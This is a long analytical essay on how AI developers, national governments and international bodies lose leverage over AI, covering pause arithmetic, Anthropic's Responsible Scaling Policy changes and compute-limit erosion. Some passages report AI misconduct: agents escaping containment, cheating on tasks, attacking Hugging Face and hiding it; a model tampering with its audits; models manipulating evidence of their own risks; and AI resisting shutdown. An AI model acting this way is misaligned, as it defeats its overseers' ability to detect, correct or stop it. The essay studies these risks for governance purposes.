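# Passing leverage over AI from developers to governments to international bodies before each loses it

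## What does it mean for an actor to lose its leverage over AI?

Three kinds of actor can deliberately change how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out. Developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. National governments write the laws those companies work under and can control the supply of compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) that AI needs. International bodies could check that countries are keeping to shared limits, although bodies with real powers over AI are so far mostly proposals.

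Developers, governments and international bodies may all lose their leverage over AI as it becomes more capable, probably at different times. A lab that is far ahead of its rivals can decide a good deal on its own. Once they catch up, it can decide much less, but a government with authority over all of them might still be able to act. An actor that expects to lose its leverage could therefore pass it along, using what remains to equip another actor that will keep its own for longer. Whether this can work depends partly on what losing leverage consists of and whether anyone can tell when it has happened.

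### Levers and leverage

A lever is a specific action open to an actor that could change how AI turns out. The main ones are these:

| Actor | Main levers | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay or withhold a model; slow or stop the training of the next one; spend more on safety research; let outside evaluators in | A place at or near the front of the field; owners and staff who will bear the cost |
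| National government | License or prohibit large training runs; track chips and inspect data centres; restrict exports or research; tax and subsidise | Knowledge of where the chips are; political and legal backing |
| International body | Check that states keep to an agreed limit; inspect data centres across borders; pass warnings between members | The consent of states; inspection methods that rivals trust |

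*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines many of the levers governments have over AI. It explains how governments might lose the option of restraint, meaning any slowing, limiting or halting of the development of more capable AI. At the international level, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

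An actor can have levers and very little leverage. Leverage is how much the actor could change the chance of a good outcome by using its levers as well as it can:

leverage = (chance of a good outcome if the actor does the best thing it can) − (chance if it carries on as it otherwise would)

If a lab's best available decision would raise the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 64 per cent, its leverage is four percentage points. Nobody can measure such figures precisely, but defining leverage this way is still useful because it excludes levers that make no difference. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information, points to weak levers among both governments and developers. Regulation, taxes and subsidies may be too slow for the pace of AI, and they are also less effective because developers know more than the officials who regulate them.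 Developers are reportedly weakening their own safety commitments under competition, for example by quietly raising the level of risk at which they add protections.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" in a related sense, to mean the expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario, such as AI research becoming fully automated by 2027 or by 2035. An actor's leverage is what it could do, whether or not it wants to. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), thinks that those best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those who most want regulation have the least leverage.

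An actor's window is the period in which its leverage is still large enough to matter. Its point of no return is the time after which it can no longer substantially change the outcome, even if the harm comes later. Lead time is the time between starting to build a capacity and being able to use it. If a government's window closes at the end of 2030 and a chip inspectorate takes three years to set up, the government has to start work by the end of 2027. If it starts in 2029, the inspectorate won't be ready until 2032, after the window has closed.

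In a handoff, an actor with leverage deliberately gives another actor a new capacity that the recipient can use later. For example, a lab makes a handoff when it teaches government inspectors to run its safety tests, but not when it publishes an essay asking the government to step in, because the essay doesn't enable the government to do anything new.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), a short post that dozens of later forum posts and comments link to. Daniel Kokotajlo, now better known for the scenario forecast "AI 2027", wrote it about career planning. People who expected AI to take power soon were avoiding plans that would take a long time to produce results, since the results might come too late. Kokotajlo shared their worry but thought a different date mattered: the one on which "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce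 the risk significantly. That could be years before any AI has political control.

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how people could lose their leverage over AI. In the first, a lab has safely confined a superhuman AI agent, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the aims its makers intend), other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The conquest may take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, narrow AI systems spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money is at stake that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had similarly argued that because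 the effects of climate change lag far behind their causes, attention should go to the time when people can still act.

A follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, added a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and in Kokotajlo's reading others could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth only picked up substantially around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, which is loose, but it shows that a contest for control can be over long before anything unusual appears in economic statistics.

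The "we" in this argument refers to the people trying to reduce the risk as a single group. In the three examples, however, different actors lose different amounts of leverage. The lab with the confined system has lost its leverage, since confining its own system does nothing about the other projects. A government could still order the projects on its territory to stop, and if some are abroad, several governments together might be able to stop them. Where money has prevented any slowdown, labs can still move some of their own budget into safety, while governments have the legal power to act but lack the votes. Where persuasion tools have cost safety advocates their audience, the advocates have lost most of their leverage, but the state still has the same physical and legal means of shutting down a data centre.

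Different actors reach the point of no return at different times. Between one actor's point and the next, the first can see its influence going while another can still use its help. Setting a single date for when "we" lose leverage overlooks this chance for a handoff.

### Whether there is a date at all

During the forum LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2020, one reader objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The exchange, in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*, uses the example of a one-kilogram ball falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. When it becomes impossible to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. A net that can absorb a momentum of X kilogram-metres per second will work until X/9.8 seconds have passed, so a net rated at 19.6 works for two seconds and a net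 twice as strong works for four.

The reader's larger complaint was that people lose influence over AI continuously. On a pessimistic view of AI, they lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Although an AI takeover would have a definite date, the loss of the ability to prevent one would not, and the reader thought it would be surprising if anything so complicated happened on a single day.

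Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He had written that the loss might be gradual and might already have begun, and he had used "we" to tie the idea to a particular group with a particular amount of influence. He also proposed measuring the loss from the influence people have now, so that the point of no return comes "when what little influence we have left mostly dries up". The critic still objected that the post presented gradual loss as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality.

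I think the critic has the better picture, judging by the example of the ball alone. The example is also a good reason to consider each actor separately, since each brings a different net.

 

Applying this idea requires a threshold, the smallest amount of leverage that still matters. An actor reaches its point of no return when its leverage falls below that threshold for good. Suppose a lab has 10 points of leverage now, 4 in one year and 1 in two years, while a government has 6 now, 5 in one year, 4 in two and 2 in three, with steady decline in between. With a threshold of 3 points, the lab reaches its point of no return after 16 months and the government after 30. With a threshold of 2 points, they reach it after 20 and 36 months, so the lab is still first. A high enough threshold can reverse the order. At 5.5 points, the government reaches its point of no return after six months and the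 lab after nine. Any claim about who loses leverage first therefore needs a stated threshold or a check that the order stays the same at other thresholds.

Kokotajlo's rule sets the threshold relative to present influence, which suits a single group planning its own work but is less suited to comparing actors. An actor that falls from 20 points to 5 has lost most of its influence but still has more than one that stayed at 3.

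Some limit on which actions count as possible is also needed. As another commenter remarked, if every conceivable action counts, there is no point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence. The best action available to an actor must therefore be one it could find and bring itself to carry out. Even with this limit, the point of no return may be visible only in hindsight. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they are reaching theirs, so he recommends acting early.

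### Hard and soft points of no return

Kokotajlo's examples include AI that people cannot stop and AI that they are unwilling to stop. Gabriel Alfour's *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025) treats these as separate points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people will not want to turn them off, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or even romantic relationships. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and thinks it would be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

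The hard point might come well before AI becomes self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as systems with their own mines, factories and robots, which could maintain themselves and expand if every human died. An AI that still relied on people to run the power stations might be able to resist shutdown if it could persuade or pay enough of them.

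An actor can lose its leverage over AI gradually, without any struggle over it. Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". On their definition, control exists only where a particular person can notice that something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and faces consequences for failing to. Each delegation can be sensible on its own, but together they can leave nobody in that position.

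One commenter on Alfour's essay doubted that the soft point deserves its name, because Alfour had also described it as a lack of geopolitical will, and political will can return. A Chinese leader could decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and make the state act on that decision. In a democracy, mass unemployment could put opponents of AI into office, though the commenter conceded that four years between elections is a very long time at the current pace. Alfour replied that he had expressed himself badly. He meant that everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains, which is much worse than temporary indifference.

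That reply saves the definition but makes the condition harder to recognise, because a captive actor and an indifferent one look much alike while the condition lasts. Barnett's ratings of what governments could undo fall between the two positions. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The last rating suggests why a temporary loss of will can do permanent damage. If a government loses interest for four years, and dangerous models meanwhile become cheap enough to train on hardware nobody monitors, it may regain the will to act but have no leverage left.

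### Three ways a window closes

An actor sometimes loses its leverage because the means of exercising it disappears. For example, a treaty might give an inspectorate the right to enter data centres in four countries, but let any of them leave at six months' notice. If one country leaves, the inspectors lose access to its data centres, even though they have the same skills and equipment as before.

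Sometimes an actor can still use its power over AI, but doing so no longer changes much. Imagine a lab that has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. When the lab was two years ahead of its competitors, keeping the promise would have delayed the public release of such a model by two years. Now a competitor that has promised nothing is three weeks behind. If the lab's next model fails the test and the lab holds it back, the public will get much the same model from the competitor by the end of the month.

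An actor can also lose its leverage when it still has the power to act but can no longer bring itself to use it. For example, a government might be legally able to shut down any AI model within a day, and have rehearsed doing so. But over five years, its hospitals, benefit offices and electricity grid have all come to run on one model. When inspectors report that the model has been tampering with its own audits, ministers ask what a week without it would do to the hospitals, and commission another report instead of shutting it down.

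These losses call for different remedies. States can renegotiate a lost right of entry if they have enough lead time. Giving a government the power to block only the lab's releases would transfer a power that has already failed; only authority over both companies would help. Extra legal powers or better inspectors would do little for the ministers. They needed to limit the country's dependence on a single model years earlier, or to leave the decision with someone who had less to lose from a shutdown.

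Outsiders can't easily tell whether an actor is unable or unwilling to act, because it does nothing in either case. A lab that would rather not pause has a motive to say that a pause would achieve nothing, though it may be right. Outsiders can test part of this claim by estimating how far behind the lab's nearest competitor is.

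## How do AI developers lose the ability to change the outcome?

A developer has some leverage over its own models because it decides how to train and test them and whether to release them. It may also have leverage over how fast and how carefully the rest of the field builds AI. It can lose either while keeping the other. Competition mostly weakens its leverage over the field, while relying on AI systems to do its research mostly weakens its leverage over its own models. Financial obligations and government orders can weaken both.

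### What a pause by one developer buys

Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival, both improve at the same speed, and the leader stops for six months. For the first four months, nobody has anything better than the leader's existing model, so the frontier (the best AI that exists anywhere) doesn't advance. Then the rival catches up and keeps improving, so the frontier advances as it would have anyway, but four months late. When the leader restarts, it is two months behind the rival.

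delay to the frontier = the shorter of (length of the pause) and (lead over the nearest rival that keeps going)

If the three labs behind the leader trail it by four, seven and twelve months, a three-month pause by the leader alone would delay the frontier by three months, but a six-year pause would delay it by only four months, because the nearest rival would catch up. The delay could reach seven months if the nearest rival also paused, and twelve if the top three labs all did.

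These periods are short compared with the time people at the labs want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A lab with a four-month lead can provide only four months of that. Amodei's plan reflects this limit. The only step it commits Anthropic to taking alone is admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. It leaves limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and between countries.

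The calculation assumes that the rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. A rival that learns from the leader may slow down when there is nothing new to learn. At 80 per cent of its former speed, it would take five months to close a four-month gap, so the pause would give the leader at least five months. But the rival can still copy the leader's existing models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. According to *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a LessWrong post, distillation campaigns against Claude used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. If copying lets the rival make four months' progress in two, the pause gives the leader only two months. The useful length of a pause therefore depends on how long the rival would need to reach the leader's level after the leader stops, which can differ a good deal from the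 gap between their release dates.

Faster research also shortens a developer's lead over its rivals. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals speed up as much, they can close a four-month gap in two months.

But rivals may follow the leader's restraint. If there is an even chance that the nearest rival will match the six-month pause, and no other lab is within six months, the expected delay rises from four months to five. Restraint has spread before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger critical of Anthropic's safety policy, credits it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. State laws in California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE) then made such frameworks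 compulsory.

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed Amodei's essay within a day of its publication in September 2026, but agreeing in public is easier than slowing down. Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic had taken much the same position in June. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did too. If every lab follows that rule and nobody can verify a pause, no lab will pause.

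### Obligations to spend

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, amended its filing with the US securities regulator and disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

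Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Its commitments for the coming year are slightly larger than that annual rate, before any salaries. If the $451.6 billion in commitments includes that first year, about $381 billion falls in the following 39 months, an average of about $117 billion a year. Anthropic has to grow a great deal to pay for this, and will struggle to do so if its models stop improving. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as having AI improve AI, and the company as expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails.

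Anthropic could still afford a short pause. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in late October, enough to cover the first year's commitments nearly twice, and customers would keep paying for its existing models. It could also use the computers for safety research instead of training a stronger model. A long pause would be much harder, because customers would move to rivals' better models while the bills kept growing.

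A lab can keep more freedom by renting compute for short periods, but this costs more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. This was one of the main reasons its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million.

Shareholder control is less of a constraint. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily vote down a decision to slow down. They could still sell, and shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's essay. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's public offering,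 so a lab can sometimes act against its financial interest.

### When a government overrules a developer

A government can force a developer to withhold a model or hand one over. According to a LessWrong post, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a Friday deadline in February 2026 to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic was refusing to permit its use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private industry, or to label the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare.

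When a government makes a lab withdraw a model, the lab loses control of that decision, but the government is still exercising restraint. Making a lab drop its own limits on use is different because it may remove a restriction that no other actor would have imposed.

Governments can also stop labs from acting together. A lab can delay frontier AI by more than its lead over rivals only if they slow down too, and competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to limit their products as a cartel. Amodei thinks some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The same article notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the White House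 does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. A lab that slowed down on its own might therefore be defying the government as well as its investors.

### Research that staff cannot fully check

A developer's leverage over its own models depends on its staff knowing what is happening inside the company. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its use of Claude to build Claude. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and a typical engineer was shipping about eight times as much each day as in 2024. If engineers spend the same number of hours on review as they did in 2024, they can give each piece of work only about an eighth of the attention.

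Anthropic concluded that if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). A lab at that point can slow to the speed of its reviewers and give up some of its lead, or it can keep its pace by checking less or letting AI systems check one another.

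In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious conduct by people or AI systems. It also acknowledges the weakness of such methods. By the time AI does this much of the research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own risks and be able to manipulate that evidence.

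A lab in this position might have the legal right to stop a training run but not know that it should. Control, as Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke define it, requires somebody to be able to notice that things have gone wrong. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's filing and found that the company became more candid about the difficulty of noticing. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

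A lab can also lose control of AI agents during an ordinary test. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and concealed what they were doing. According to Martin, OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". The loss was temporary, but a developer that finds out only afterwards has to hope the damage is small enough to repair.

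### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with required safeguards. It implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The promise applied whether or not other developers did the same.

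People disagreed about how binding Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". A commenter on the post said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was bound in this way, and had invited them to hold the company to it.

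In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for safety. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which careful developers who paused while others continued would let the least careful set the pace and would lose their own ability to do safety research. The company also told Business Insider that competition had grown and effective regulation was lacking, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

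This reasoning fits the calculation of what a unilateral pause would achieve, and adds that the developer that pauses would lose its place at the front. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in advance, when a pause might still have made a difference.

An appendix kept a narrower commitment. It applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". So it promises to wait for roughly as long as waiting alone would delay the frontier. Separately, if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to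 delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. But it gave up a rule that outsiders could hold it to. An unconditional promise may also influence the field more than the freedom to pause does, since rivals and legislators can copy a rule.

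By July the policy had a more exact threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because AI has taken over research work. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings two years' progress, or a gain of about 81-fold.

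On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, so outsiders can't assess the forecast.

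Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. At that point it plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its internal work, test its models' alignment and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish the findings for outside review. The industry recommendations go much further. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is not committed to meeting that standard on its own, and when it disclosed the result it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the February wording of the appendix, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close and could not yet show that the risk was contained, or if it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model had contained the risk and its own safeguards fell short of theirs.

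The older policy might not have stopped anything either. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it set the safeguards required at each capability level and backed them with a commitment to pause. In November Anthropic might have had the required safeguards ready, or it might have rewritten the requirement. Either way, it would have had to explain publicly why it was going ahead, which is a weak constraint but more than the present policy imposes.

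### Whether developers' leverage is growing

There is a good case that developers have more leverage now than in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little from such weak models about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. If that is right, four months of restraint now would improve safety more than it would have in 2023.

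Developers are also the only ones who can do some of this work, because they have the strongest models before anyone else, the training records, and the people who know how the systems were built. This knowledge makes companies hard to regulate, but it also makes their cooperation valuable. Their employees can also influence public debate. A warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, helped prompt the calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

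Faster research doesn't necessarily make a lead less useful for safety. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a rival closes a four-month gap in two months, but the leader's safety team also does four months' work in that time. The lead allows less safety work only if safety research speeds up less than capabilities research, which may well happen where safety work depends on people checking results.

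Much of this growth is in developers' leverage over their own models. As models become more dangerous, it matters more whether any one lab is careful, but only up to a point. In the table's example, three labs each have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises if one lab or all three make their models perfectly safe.

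| Chance that each lab causes a catastrophe | Gain if one lab becomes safe | Gain if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| 33% | 14.8 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 93.6 |

One lab's care reduces the chance of catastrophe most when each lab's risk of causing one is about a third. Above that, it helps less because the other two labs will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Real risks are neither equal nor independent, but the example shows how a developer's leverage could be growing today and still run out later. As the risk rises, making all three labs safe keeps getting more valuable, but one lab can't do that unless the other two cooperate, and it has no authority to make them.

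## How do national governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

A government can order every developer on its territory to slow down, but the order may fail if officials can't find the computers involved or if developers abroad carry on. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which developments would cause governments to lose the power to restrain AI, whether or not any government wants to use it today.

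### What governments would be keeping

In Barnett's view, the major governments have kept the option of restraint if they could restrict frontier development enough once they came to believe that continuing it was unacceptably risky.

How much governments must restrict AI depends on which models they need to prevent. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build another model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model that is harmless to the public but very good at AI research could therefore qualify.

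The regime he has in mind comes from the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed. States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into data centres where monitoring equipment can detect prohibited training, and they track chip production closely enough to know that new chips go there too. They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on getting the same capability from less compute. Each state lets its rivals check that it is complying. People can keep using existing models.

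This is a demanding standard, but Barnett argues that lesser aims require most of the same capabilities. A government that only wants to slow training, or to insist on certain safety techniques, must still know who is training what. He accepts that these capabilities matter less to governments that would settle for lower assurance and rely on legal liability or companies' own reports. A government could therefore lose the ability to restrain AI but keep some leverage, for instance by making developers pay for the damage their models do.

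### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, in four groups. He rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | Tampering with chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Erosion of compute limits | | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer |
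| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Governments start with an advantage in tracking hardware, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres to inspection. Even tracking most chips may not be enough. If the world had 20 million AI chips and governments could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 200,000 would still be enough for a very large training run.

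Political obstacles can stop governments from restraining AI even when the technical means exist. Investors build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, companies lobby against limits, and the public may not want to give up a technology it uses every day. A war between the United States and China would make talks on mutual inspection practically impossible.

One pathway often leads to another. For example, engineers might discover a way to fool the devices that monitor chips. States would then stop trusting one another's declarations and refuse inspections, and an uninspected state might train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could fix the devices and resume talks, so Barnett rates the tampering and the refusal as reversible. But he rates developing the model as almost impossible to reverse, and eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead to it directly.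 A government can therefore recover from a reversible failure only until somebody takes advantage of it to train such a model.

These ratings are judgements, and Barnett gives no probabilities or dates for them. The distinction between political and technical losses is still useful because the events of 2026 partly test it.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it. To prevent training, a government can concentrate on a few very large sites, but to prevent people from using a finished model, it has to watch every cluster big enough to run one. Dividing 100,000 chips into groups of eight would create 12,500 such clusters.

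Use of a trained model is a particular problem when the model can do AI research. Copies of it could look for better algorithms without a large training run, and each one they found would reduce the compute needed to train the next dangerous model.

Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies and saved earlier versions on different machines. Inspectors could watch a developer erase every copy they knew of, but they couldn't show that no others existed. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker can sometimes work out a model's weights by measuring the hardware while it runs, and the developer's own staff are in the best position to do this. Once rivals know a model has existed,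 they have to assume it might still exist. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, which is why he thinks governments should prevent such models from being trained at all.

If a developer trained such a model anyway and kept it private, governments would at least have to monitor what that company ran on its computers and watch for theft of the weights. If the weights became public, anyone with a few suitable chips could use them. If the model could survive without human help, governments might be left with measures like those considered in a RAND report that Barnett cites, such as shutting down the internet's infrastructure or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. A pulse might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

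Anthropic's November disclosure about AI-accelerated research suggests that some developers may already be close to this point. Whether the models Anthropic expects to build meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous depends on how much help with research counts as substantial, which he notes nobody yet knows how to measure. On a strict reading, governments would soon need to monitor how leading labs use their models as well as how they train them.

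### How quickly a limit on compute wears out

Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today, and governments can't reliably detect clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The limit stops working once better algorithms have reduced the chips needed by a factor of 1,000:

years until the limit fails = log(chips needed now ÷ largest undetected cluster) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table also includes a slower rate for comparison.

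| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 33,333 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1,667 | 1.7 |

At tenfold a year, a chip inspectorate that took three years to set up would open just as the limit failed. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more owners of small clusters. After five years at this rate, a single chip would be enough, and Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible by then.

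The years in the table are counted from when a run of 100,000 chips can first produce a catastrophically dangerous model. The wait after that could be shorter than the table suggests. If a developer could link ten hidden clusters of 100 chips over the internet without losing efficiency, it would need only a hundredfold improvement. At threefold a year, that would take 4.2 years instead of 6.3. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

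Restricting research would make the limit last longer. If restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from tenfold to twofold, the limit would last ten years instead of three. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so officials could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work. Monitoring these people would achieve much less if AI systems were doing the research.

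### The "governance window"

Compute limits also look temporary from a different angle. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

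loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155)

The loss never falls below 1.7, however much compute a developer uses. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that floor, so the leader gets less and less for its money. With these figures, the gap between the two developers widens for 3.3 years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader by then spends about $340 million on a training run and the meek developer still only $1,000.

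Gundlach and colleagues suggest that there may be a "governance window" while a few organisations' models are far ahead of everyone else's. Regulators can then aim their rules at those few organisations, and trusted organisations can learn to handle such models before everyone has them. This concentration also lets small groups accumulate power. Once the gap closes, limiting compute may no longer keep frontier capabilities away from the public, and governments would have to monitor far more systems or regulate something else, such as data or algorithms.

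Barnett's window could close while the leader was still far ahead, because a small group becomes dangerous once it reaches a certain level of capability. With the growth rates in *Meek Models*, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1,000 after about 8.4 years. A large lead would help the public only if the leader could use it to protect everyone else.

The two papers also differ on speed. Gundlach and colleagues think that faster investment by a safe organisation could improve safety, because the organisation would have powerful models long before the public and more time to study them. Barnett considers training a catastrophically dangerous model a loss of control in itself, because nobody can verify afterwards that it was deleted. Who is right depends largely on whether an organisation could protect such a model from theft and misuse for years.

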